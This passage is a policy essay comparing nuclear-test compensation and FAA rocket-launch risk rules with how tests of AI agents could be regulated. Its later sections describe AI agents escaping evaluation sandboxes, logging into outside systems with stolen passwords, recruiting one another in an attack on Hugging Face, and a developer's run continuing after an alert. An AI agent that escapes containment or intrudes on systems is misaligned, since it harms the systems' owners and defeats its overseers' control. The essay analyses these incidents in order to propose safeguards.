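The one real advantage of this kind of payment is speed. Ten months was quick compared with everything that followed, and no fisherman had to prove that a foreign military had been negligent. But the two governments agreed on the sum before anyone could know how the crew's health would develop. Hundreds of other boats had also brought home contaminated fish, and their crews had little prospect of an American payment if they fell ill later.

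### The Marshall Islands tribunal

The Marshallese waited much longer for a settlement. By the 1980s they were suing for more than $5 billion in American courts. Those suits were ended by the Compact of Free Association, which took effect in 1986 and governs relations between the United States and the Marshall Islands. In exchange, the United States paid $150 million into a fund, which the *Section 177 Agreement* describes as a means to address past, present and future consequences of the tests "in perpetuity".

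The two sides planned to invest the money and spend about $18 million a year. GAO's *Marshall Islands*, a report by Congress's auditors, describes a 15-year schedule that divided the payments between the four most affected atolls and other uses, including awards by a new Nuclear Claims Tribunal. The tribunal had $45.75 million for awards over the 15 years. It made claims for illness fairly simple by listing diseases and presuming that the tests had caused them in anyone who had lived in the islands at the time.

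The Nuclear Claims Tribunal could decide what each claim was worth, but it could not raise the money to pay. It awarded more than $91 million for personal injuries and $2.3 billion for property damage, according to EBSCO, a publisher of reference databases. The tribunal awarded the people of Bikini $563,315,500, of which they received about $2.3 million, or 0.4%. The compensation fund had run out by 2009.

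The agreement allowed the Marshall Islands to ask Congress for more money if new damage came to light that made the settlement "manifestly inadequate". It did so in 2000, in a petition printed in the Congressional Record's *Petitions and Memorials* (2000). In a report released in January 2005, the State Department concluded that the petition did not meet the agreement's conditions. Congress has not paid the awards, and American courts refused to reopen the claims.

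The United States had some arguments in its favor. The Congressional Research Service's *Republic of the Marshall Islands Changed Circumstances Petition to Congress* cites estimates that the country had spent more than $500 million on compensation and related help by 2004. A tribunal awarding somebody else's money also has little reason to limit its awards, and American officials disputed how it had valued land and the cost of cleaning it. These are good reasons to let the payer challenge an award before a neutral judge, but the agreement left the decision to Congress, which would have had to provide the money and had no duty to pay even if circumstances had changed.

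Poor access to records probably weakened the islanders' position when their compensation was set. In 1979 the Marshallese senator Tony de Brum asked what an American ship had measured on his home atoll, Likiep, in the week after the Bravo test. Officials replied that the available data did not include the results, although the task force's 1954 safety report contained them. Kunkle and Ristvet attribute such failures to poor research and deny that anyone was hiding the documents.

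### Fixed payments at home

Americans who lived downwind of the Nevada test site first sued the government. In 1984 a federal judge found that the government had negligently failed to warn them properly. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1987 because American law protects the government from lawsuits over policy choices, even careless ones. Congress responded in 1990 with the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, or RECA.

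Under RECA, a person who lived in a listed area during the tests and later developed a listed disease receives a fixed sum. The claimant does not have to prove that radiation caused the illness, as the journalist Silversmith notes. Most lawsuits would fail if they required that proof, because a doctor can rarely tell whether fallout or something else caused a particular cancer. The government will pay some people whose cancer had another cause, but that seems better than decades of litigation. By July 2025 it had awarded more than $2.736 billion to 42,579 claimants, an average of about $64,000 each, according to *Congress restores ‘Downwinder’ funds, expands eligibility*.

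Compensating people from a fixed list excludes anyone lawmakers leave off it. People who lived near the first nuclear explosion, in New Mexico in July 1945, could not claim as downwinders for the next 80 years. The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) also excluded uranium miners who started work after 1971. Congress then let the programme lapse, and the government stopped accepting new claims after 10 June 2024. Downwinders diagnosed with cancer that summer had to wait over a year to apply.

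Congress revived the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) on 4 July 2025. Roll Call's *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people* (2025) reports that the new law covers people who lived in New Mexico for at least a year between 1944 and 1962. The law also raised payments to $100,000, up from $50,000 for people who lived downwind of the tests and $75,000 for those who took part in them. Prices had more than doubled since 1990, so $100,000 buys less than the original $50,000 did. The U.S. Department of Justice calls the payments "partial restitution".

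The programme is temporary again, and applications are due by 31 December 2027, according to the New Mexico Department of Health's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)*. The Office of Rep. Moylan's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) summarises a bill that would widen the programme further, on the grounds that it still leaves out exposed communities, including Guam, which Moylan represents.

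| Scheme | How the amount was set | What a claimant had to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to Japan, 1955 | One sum agreed between governments | Japan's government divided the money | It closed the matter before later illness was known |
| Marshall Islands fund, 1986 | $150 million, plus investment income | For illness, residence and a listed disease | Awards were many times larger than the fund |
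| RECA, 1990 | A fixed sum per person, with no fixed total | Residence or work, and a listed disease | Congress decides who qualifies and when claims end |

RECA has worked better than the Marshall Islands fund mainly because its total could grow with the number of valid claims. It is much easier to set a payment per injury in advance than to predict how many people will be injured. The downwinders, unlike the Marshallese, could also vote for members of Congress. American nuclear power insurance has a similar gap, since victims of a very large accident would depend on a later vote in Congress for compensation beyond what the insurance covers.

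### How other countries stopped the fallout

The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* credits the BRAVO accident with helping start the movement that led to the 1963 test-ban treaty. Marshall Islanders had petitioned for an end to tests in their area as early as May 1954, but the United States kept testing there until 1958.

The 1963 treaty bans its parties from testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allows underground tests as long as no radioactive debris leaves the testing country's territory. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could therefore keep developing weapons, and did. Underground tests sometimes leaked, and in 1970 the Baneberry test in Nevada vented a large radioactive cloud. Still, moving the tests underground removed most of the danger to outsiders without requiring the three governments to agree on whether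 the weapons were worth having.

The treaty's scope depended largely on which tests each side could detect. Each could already detect the other's atmospheric explosions. An American aircraft had picked up debris from the first Soviet bomb in 1949, before Moscow had announced anything. Small underground explosions were hard to distinguish from earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so they left underground tests out of the treaty.

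France did not sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, and from 1966 it tested in the atmosphere over French Polynesia. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. Australia argued that it alone had the right to decide whether its people should be exposed to fallout on its own territory. Because the doses in Australia were small, this claim was about consent as much as harm.

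In June 1973 the International Court of Justice told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia and New Zealand while the case continued. France denied that the court had authority over the matter, refused to appear, and tested that summer and the next. In 1974 it announced that it would move its tests underground. The court then ruled, by nine votes to six, that France's public statements were legally binding and that there was nothing left to decide. Australia and New Zealand got what they wanted, but the court never ruled on whether a country may drop fallout on its neighbours. The case began seven years after France's first test in the Pacific, which is a reason not to rely on courts to stop a test in time.

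### What independent detection changed

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would forbid all nuclear explosions. It is not yet in force because several countries that must ratify it have not done so, but most of its planned monitoring network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories is already working. Seismometers record shaking in the ground, underwater microphones and low-frequency sound detectors pick up explosions in the sea and air, and filters catch radioactive particles and gases. The first three can locate an explosion within hours. The filters take longer, but they can show that it was nuclear.

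North Korea's first test, in 2006, was very small, yet seismic stations around the world recorded it. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon consistent with a release from the test site. All member states receive the data, so a small country without spy satellites does not have to rely on what the tester or its rivals say.

In 1954 the *Lucky Dragon* provided evidence of fallout by accident. Once scientists in Japan had the ash and doctors were treating the crew, the Atomic Energy Commission could no longer control what the public knew. A permanent monitoring network collects such evidence without relying on an accident. It also lets governments sign a limit that they would otherwise fear their rivals were secretly breaking.

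Detecting a nuclear test isn't enough to stop a determined government or to get the people exposed compensated. North Korea tested five more times after its first test was detected. The Marshallese had plenty of evidence that fallout had reached them, but their claims failed for other reasons.

### How far AI tests resemble nuclear tests

The injuries from nuclear tests were far worse than any known harm from an AI test. Fallout caused cancers and burns, and the people of Bikini, whom the US Navy moved off their atoll in 1946, have never been able to resettle it permanently. Hugging Face, which was affected by an AI test, replaced its passwords and kept operating. Money is a better remedy for most of the harm AI tests have done so far than for nuclear test injuries, because a sum that would be insultingly small on Rongelap could fully repay a company for a week of forensic work.

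Radiation also follows known physical laws. Scientists can measure it, predict how quickly it will fade and list the diseases it causes, which makes a scheme like RECA workable. Nobody can make similar predictions about where an escaped AI agent might go. A fund could still pay fixed sums for common kinds of intrusion, but claimants would usually need the developer's logs to show that the agent had entered their systems.

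The nuclear testers were governments, which could block lawsuits and classify the evidence. Most AI developers are companies, which courts can order to pay compensation and hand over documents, so victims of AI tests have a better legal position than the downwinders had. But companies don't last as long as governments. An AI company might not survive ten years after a test, whereas the United States was able to pay New Mexicans 80 years after the first nuclear test.

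Independent detection is the hardest feature of nuclear testing to reproduce for AI tests. The people of Rongelap saw Bravo's flash and felt its heat from about 100 miles away, and instruments on other continents can detect an explosion of that size. An AI agent that logs in with a stolen password gives no such signal. Website owners could pool their records of suspicious traffic, but those might show only that the same visitor had used several of their sites.

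## How well do launch rules protect the people under a rocket's path?

The governments that tested nuclear weapons decided for themselves how much risk other people should bear. By contrast, a private company that wants to launch a rocket from the United States needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). To get one, the company must keep the risk to the public below fixed limits, arrange warnings for ships and aircraft, and buy insurance. If the rocket fails, the company must investigate before it flies again.

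### The limits

Part 450 of the FAA's regulations (*Safety Requirements*, Code of Federal Regulations) sets two main limits on the risk from each launch. The public as a whole may face no more than 0.0001 expected casualties (people killed or seriously injured), or an average of one per 10,000 launches. Any one person may face no more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty.

Suppose a rocket has a 1 in 100 chance of dropping debris over an inhabited area with 10 people per square kilometre. The debris has a casualty area of 0.001 square kilometres, which is the total area in which it would hurt anyone standing there. If it falls, it would hurt 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 people on average. Multiplying by the 1 in 100 chance gives 0.0001 expected casualties, which equals the collective limit. A real analysis repeats this calculation for each way the rocket could fail at each stage of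 the flight, then adds up the results.

The individual limit prevents a company from putting all of that risk on a few people. If the debris could land anywhere in 100 square kilometres, each of the 1,000 residents there has a one-in-ten-million chance of being hurt. If it could land only within 5 square kilometres, each of the 50 residents there has a two-in-a-million chance, which is twice the individual limit, although the collective risk is the same.

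The company must also show that no foreseeable failure, however unlikely, would cause more than 0.001 casualties on average *if it happened*. The figure in the example is 0.01, ten times too high, so the company would need either a very good record with that rocket or a system that ends the flight when the rocket crosses limits set before launch. It can't let a failing rocket fly on towards people to collect data about the failure, because the FAA does not count that as a useful mission.

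Companies also can't base the chance of failure on their engineers' confidence. For a rocket with fewer than two flights, they must consider how other new rockets from similar programmes performed. After that, they must consider every flight of the rocket itself. An unreliable rocket may still fly if few people live under its path. If the chance of debris in the example were one in two, the launch would meet the collective limit over an area with one person per five square kilometres.

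One weakness of the limits is that they apply to each launch separately, so the total risk grows with the number of launches. In May 2025 the FAA let SpaceX increase launches of Starship, its largest rocket, from five to 25 a year. If every launch were exactly at the collective limit, the expected rate would rise from one casualty in 2,000 years to one in 400.

The collective limit also leaves out people in aircraft. Companies must keep the chance that dangerous debris hits an aircraft to no more than one in a million, however many people are on board. If such a hit killed all 300 people on an airliner, the expected number of deaths could reach 0.0003, three times the collective limit for people on the ground.

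### Who pays when debris lands?

The FAA bases the amount of insurance a launch company must carry on the maximum probable loss. For outside parties, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Responsibility* defines this as the largest loss with a probability of at least one in ten million. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a launch has a one-in-ten-million chance of doing $400 million of damage and a one-in-a-billion chance of doing $20 billion. The company must insure for $400 million, because the larger accident is too unlikely to count.

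The required insurance never exceeds $500 million, and it can be lower if insurers don't offer that much at a reasonable price. Wccftech's *SpaceX Gets FAA Starship Flight 9 Approval* reports that Starship's ninth flight needed the full $500 million. For claims above the insurance, the government may pay up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or about $4 billion today. The U.S. Code excludes harm from the company's wilful misconduct from this coverage. Congress must provide the money, so victims of a very large accident would depend on a vote, as they would under the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear plants.

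A launch company's insurer still has to pay outside parties' claims if the company goes bankrupt, and an unpaid premium does not cancel the policy. Similar terms would help people harmed by a small AI evaluator that a large claim would bankrupt. But launch insurance covers only injury and damage to tangible property. An airline can't claim for the fuel it burns avoiding debris, and under a similar policy for AI tests, a company couldn't claim for the cost of checking its servers.

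If debris lands abroad, the United Nations' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972) makes the launching state "absolutely liable" for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so the victim's government does not have to prove that anyone was careless. A country is liable for anything launched from its territory, including by a private company. The victim's government normally has a year to claim, but can revise the claim later if the damage turns out to be worse. The payment should put the victim where it would have been without the damage, which is how Nozick defines full compensation. The treaty does not cover the launching state's own citizens, so a Texan hit by Starship debris would have to rely on American law.

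Canada brought the best-known claim under the treaty. On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over northern Canada. The Government of Canada's *Previous nuclear incidents and accidents* reports that the breakup scattered radioactive material over 124,000 square kilometres and that the clean-up recovered only about 0.1% of the satellite's power source. In its statement of claim, which appears in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), published by Japan's space agency, JAXA, Canada complained that the Soviet Union had not warned it about the re-entry and had taken months to answer urgent questions about the reactor. Meanwhile, Canadian teams had to search for debris, some of it radioactive enough to kill.

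Canada spent almost C$14 million on the search and clean-up. It claimed about C$6 million because, as *After the Fall* explains, it left out what it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about a fifth of the full cost, in a settlement that did not expressly admit liability.

The settlement left open whether the cost of searching for damage counts as damage. Canada argued that it did, since the debris had made land unfit for use and Canada had a duty to prevent further harm. Victims of AI tests would often need to win a similar argument, because much of their cost comes from finding out what an agent did. Under absolute liability, Canada didn't have to prove carelessness, but it still had to negotiate with a government it could not force to pay. If the two sides can't agree, the treaty provides for a claims commission, but its decision is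 binding only if both sides have agreed to be bound by it.

### Starship over the Caribbean

Since 2023, SpaceX has been testing Starship, a rocket about 400 feet tall, on flights from the Texas coast that cross busy Caribbean airspace. In 2022 the FAA predicted that the effect on air traffic would be "minor or minimal", according to the news organisation ProPublica. The first three flights of 2025 all failed.

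| Flight in 2025 | When pilots learned of the danger area | Aircraft affected | How long the airspace was closed | Where debris fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 7, 16 January | After the explosion | At least 11 in the closed area | About 86 minutes | Turks and Caicos, where it damaged a car |
| Flight 8, 6 March | 1 hour 40 minutes before lift-off | At least five in the danger zones | About 30 minutes | The Bahamas, among other places |
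| Flight 9, 27 May | Before launch, when the FAA closed the airspace | Most rerouted beforehand; one diverted and one held for 24 minutes after the booster exploded | Throughout the launch window | Inside the closed area, according to the FAA; pieces later washed up in Mexico |

Warnings were slow on Flight 7. Launch companies must report a failure immediately through an FAA hotline, but SpaceX did not, according to FAA documents that The Wall Street Journal obtained and To Vima describes. Controllers in Miami first heard about the explosion from pilots who could see the debris. The FAA activated the no-fly zones four minutes after Starship's data began to cut out, and SpaceX took another 15 minutes to confirm that the rocket was breaking up. Two aircraft flew so close together that a controller had to intervene.

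An Iberia flight with 283 people on board did not have enough fuel to wait. A controller told the pilot that he could cross the closed area only at his own risk, and the plane landed safely in Puerto Rico. Gizmodo reports that the FAA documents described an "extreme safety risk" to three aircraft carrying 450 people. The FAA told ProPublica that it limits the number of aircraft exposed, which makes a catastrophe "extremely improbable". Even if that is right, the Iberia pilot had to choose between running out of fuel and crossing the closed area, and he could have avoided both dangers with an earlier warning.

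The reopening times depended on uncertain estimates. After Flight 7 the FAA reopened the airspace in under an hour and a half, but a SpaceX executive, Shana Diez, later said the debris had taken "hours" to reach the ground. After Flight 8 the US Space Force told the FAA that all the debris was down within about 30 minutes, but it had calculated this time without tracking the debris as it fell. A later map by the government's ocean agency, partly based on SpaceX's data, showed a possible debris area more than three times the size of the area the FAA had closed for Flight 7. The agencies replied that the two weren't directly comparable because the map covered many possible launches.

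The FAA allowed Flight 8 to go ahead while the investigation into Flight 7 was still open. It had checked that safety-critical systems, such as the one that destroys an off-course rocket, had worked. Flight 8 then failed at almost the same point in its ascent. The Space Review reports that SpaceX attributed the Flight 7 failure to fuel leaks caused by vibration and the Flight 8 failure to an engine part. If so, a perfect repair after Flight 7 would not have prevented the Flight 8 failure. OpenAI had the same difficulty when it restarted its evaluations in July 2026, because it learned little from fixing the known flaws about the ones its agents would find next.

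In May 2025 Stephen Doughty, a British minister, asked the United States to consider moving Starship's launch site or flight path away from Britain's Caribbean territories, or at least changing the time of the next launch. He also wanted more information about safety measures, and enough warning for the territories to tell their residents, ProPublica reported. The FAA approved Flight 9 the day after it received the request, but the launch could not go ahead until the agency either finished the Flight 8 investigation or decided separately that Starship could return to flight. A week later the FAA made that separate decision.

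Britain got some of what it wanted. Via Satellite (2025) reports that the FAA extended the aircraft hazard area from about 885 to 1,600 nautical miles. *SpaceX gets updated Starship launch license but still awaits Flight 9 approval* quotes the agency's explanation that SpaceX had revised its safety analysis after the last failure and planned to reuse a booster for the first time. Kelvin Coleman, who then ran the FAA's space office, told ProPublica that the Caribbean governments' concerns had also helped persuade the agency. The launch took place outside peak hours, but the hazard area still covered nearly all of Turks and Caicos, whose main airport had to close during the launch window.

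The larger closed area probably made Flight 9 much safer for airline passengers. It also shifted some of the burden of the test onto airlines and islanders, since the FAA expected the closure to affect at least 175 flights. A company that had to pay for the resulting delays would have a reason to launch less often or choose a less crowded route.

SpaceX gave the government its estimates of where the debris fell, but the FAA has not made them public. For *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship*, Vogell and Philip (2026) obtained a heavily redacted report showing that SpaceX had used tourists' videos to help track the debris from one explosion. The FAA again refused to release information that would reveal where it landed. Visitors to the islands therefore helped supply the evidence, but residents can't use it to check whether the next hazard area is large enough.

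The FAA grounded Starship again in May 2026, after Flight 12's booster crashed into the Gulf of Mexico without hurting anyone. Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026) explains that SpaceX led the investigation, but the FAA took part in every step and had to approve the final report. The agency closed its review on 13 July, which cleared the way for the next flight, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight* (2026). No AI developer had to pass a check this strong before restarting its tests that summer.

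Most changes since Flight 7 have been to how the FAA applies the rules. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Transportation Department to reconsider Part 450 to speed up licensing, but a year later the limits for the public and for aircraft were the same as before the explosions. Vogell and Philip report that the FAA has also warned airlines that launches could "significantly reduce safety". The FAA's environmental decision on additional Starship routes covers flights over Florida, which would require the agency to hold other aircraft on the ground.

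Coleman said the risk from the 2025 failures stayed within the FAA's limits. Nobody was hurt, but three flights can't confirm a limit of one casualty in 10,000 launches. By the rule of thumb for rare events, confirming it would take about 30,000 launches without a casualty. Outsiders can check only the inputs to the calculation, such as how often the rocket fails, where the pieces go and how long they take to land. The reopening times in particular give good reason to doubt some of these inputs. The rules seem to have protected people on the ground fairly well, largely by keeping the rocket over water, but they left airline passengers too dependent on warnings during the first two failures.

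### Would a numerical limit work for AI tests?

An AI regulator could copy the calculation by multiplying the chance that an agent escapes by the number of systems it would enter and the average loss at each. But nobody knows these figures nearly as well as engineers know a rocket's path. Physics limits where debris can fall, whereas an escaped agent might reach almost any computer on the internet.

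Unlike debris, an agent can also search for targets. Doubling the population under a rocket's path roughly doubles the expected casualties, but adding a thousand well-defended servers to the internet hardly changes the risk from an agent. Adding one badly defended server that holds what the agent is searching for could increase it greatly. Agents can also recruit one another, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face, so adding up their individual risks would underestimate the total.

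Even the estimated chance of escape depends on which runs the developer counts. Anthropic's first review put the rate at about one run in 23,500, but its wider search implies a rate of one incident in about 120 million transcripts. A developer that wanted to meet a limit would prefer the second figure, although most of those transcripts came from runs that had little chance of reaching anyone. A regulator would have to require developers to calculate the rate from comparable runs, with similar tasks, network access and safeguards.

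The FAA's rule for new rockets would help here. A new AI model would start with the record of other developers' recent models in similar tests, and its own record would count for more as it completed more runs. For this to work, developers would have to report the number of runs as well as the number of escapes, and search the runs thoroughly enough to find the escapes.

The calculation would also have to predict real accidents. A presentation by the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety recommends that risk tools match benchmark data, and Part 450 requires results that agree with past mishaps or are more cautious. Before each batch of tests, AI developers could predict how many agents will try to leave the sandbox and how many will succeed. They could place decoy servers outside it on a closed network to measure how far the agents get, and learn what an intrusion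 costs from real victims' invoices. If the predictions held up across several new models, a numerical limit on ordinary intrusions would be meaningful.

The same evidence would be of very little use in estimating the chance of a disaster. No amount of data on $300,000 break-ins can establish whether a run has a one-in-ten-million or a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a $10 billion loss. A developer could put either number into the formula, and a regulator would have no good way to tell which was right. A limit based on such a number could do harm if it let a developer treat a guess as proof that a dangerous test was safe.

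The FAA's rule on the consequences of failure is more promising because it doesn't require an estimate of how likely failure is. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would assume that its agent escapes, then show how much damage the agent could do before somebody stopped it. The developer can reduce that damage by removing passwords from the test environment, limiting its connections and shortening runs. The remaining damage would be hard to estimate, but a reviewer could check these precautions.

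A numerical standard would also suit the control that stops a run. The FAA requires its most demanding type of flight safety system to have a design reliability of 99.9%, at 95% confidence. A software company could demonstrate that level with about 3,000 successful shutdown drills in a row, which would be practical for software but not for rockets. The drills should begin with the alert, since a shutdown command is useless if nothing triggers it. The company could run far fewer tests of whether tired staff make the right decision at night, so it could not claim the same reliability for that step.

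Other launch rules don't depend on an estimate of risk. A launch company must report any mishap to the FAA within 24 hours, or immediately if someone has been killed or seriously injured. Within five days it must also send a written report that lists where hazardous debris landed. If a similar rule had applied to AI tests, with the deadline counted from discovery, an Australian regulator would have known about the Medicare breach about four weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. Launch companies must also set rest periods for safety-critical staff and appoint a safety official with direct access to the person who approves the launch.

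The FAA does not count gathering data about a failure as a useful mission, and a similar rule would be especially valuable for AI tests. Under such a rule, the chance to learn from the agents' behaviour would not have been a reason for OpenAI to let its run continue after the alert of 27 June.

A regulator would also need to define an accident so that not every successful hacking exercise counts as one. Under Part 450, a company may agree with the FAA in advance that a test could destroy its rocket. The damage then doesn't count as a mishap if nobody is killed or seriously injured, no unrelated property is damaged and no hazardous debris leaves the agreed area. Under a similar rule for AI tests, damage to the simulated network would not count as an accident, but any unauthorised action on a system outside it would require a report and an investigation. The developer would not first have to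 decide whether the escape had shown a "materially greater catastrophic risk", as it might under California's SB 53.
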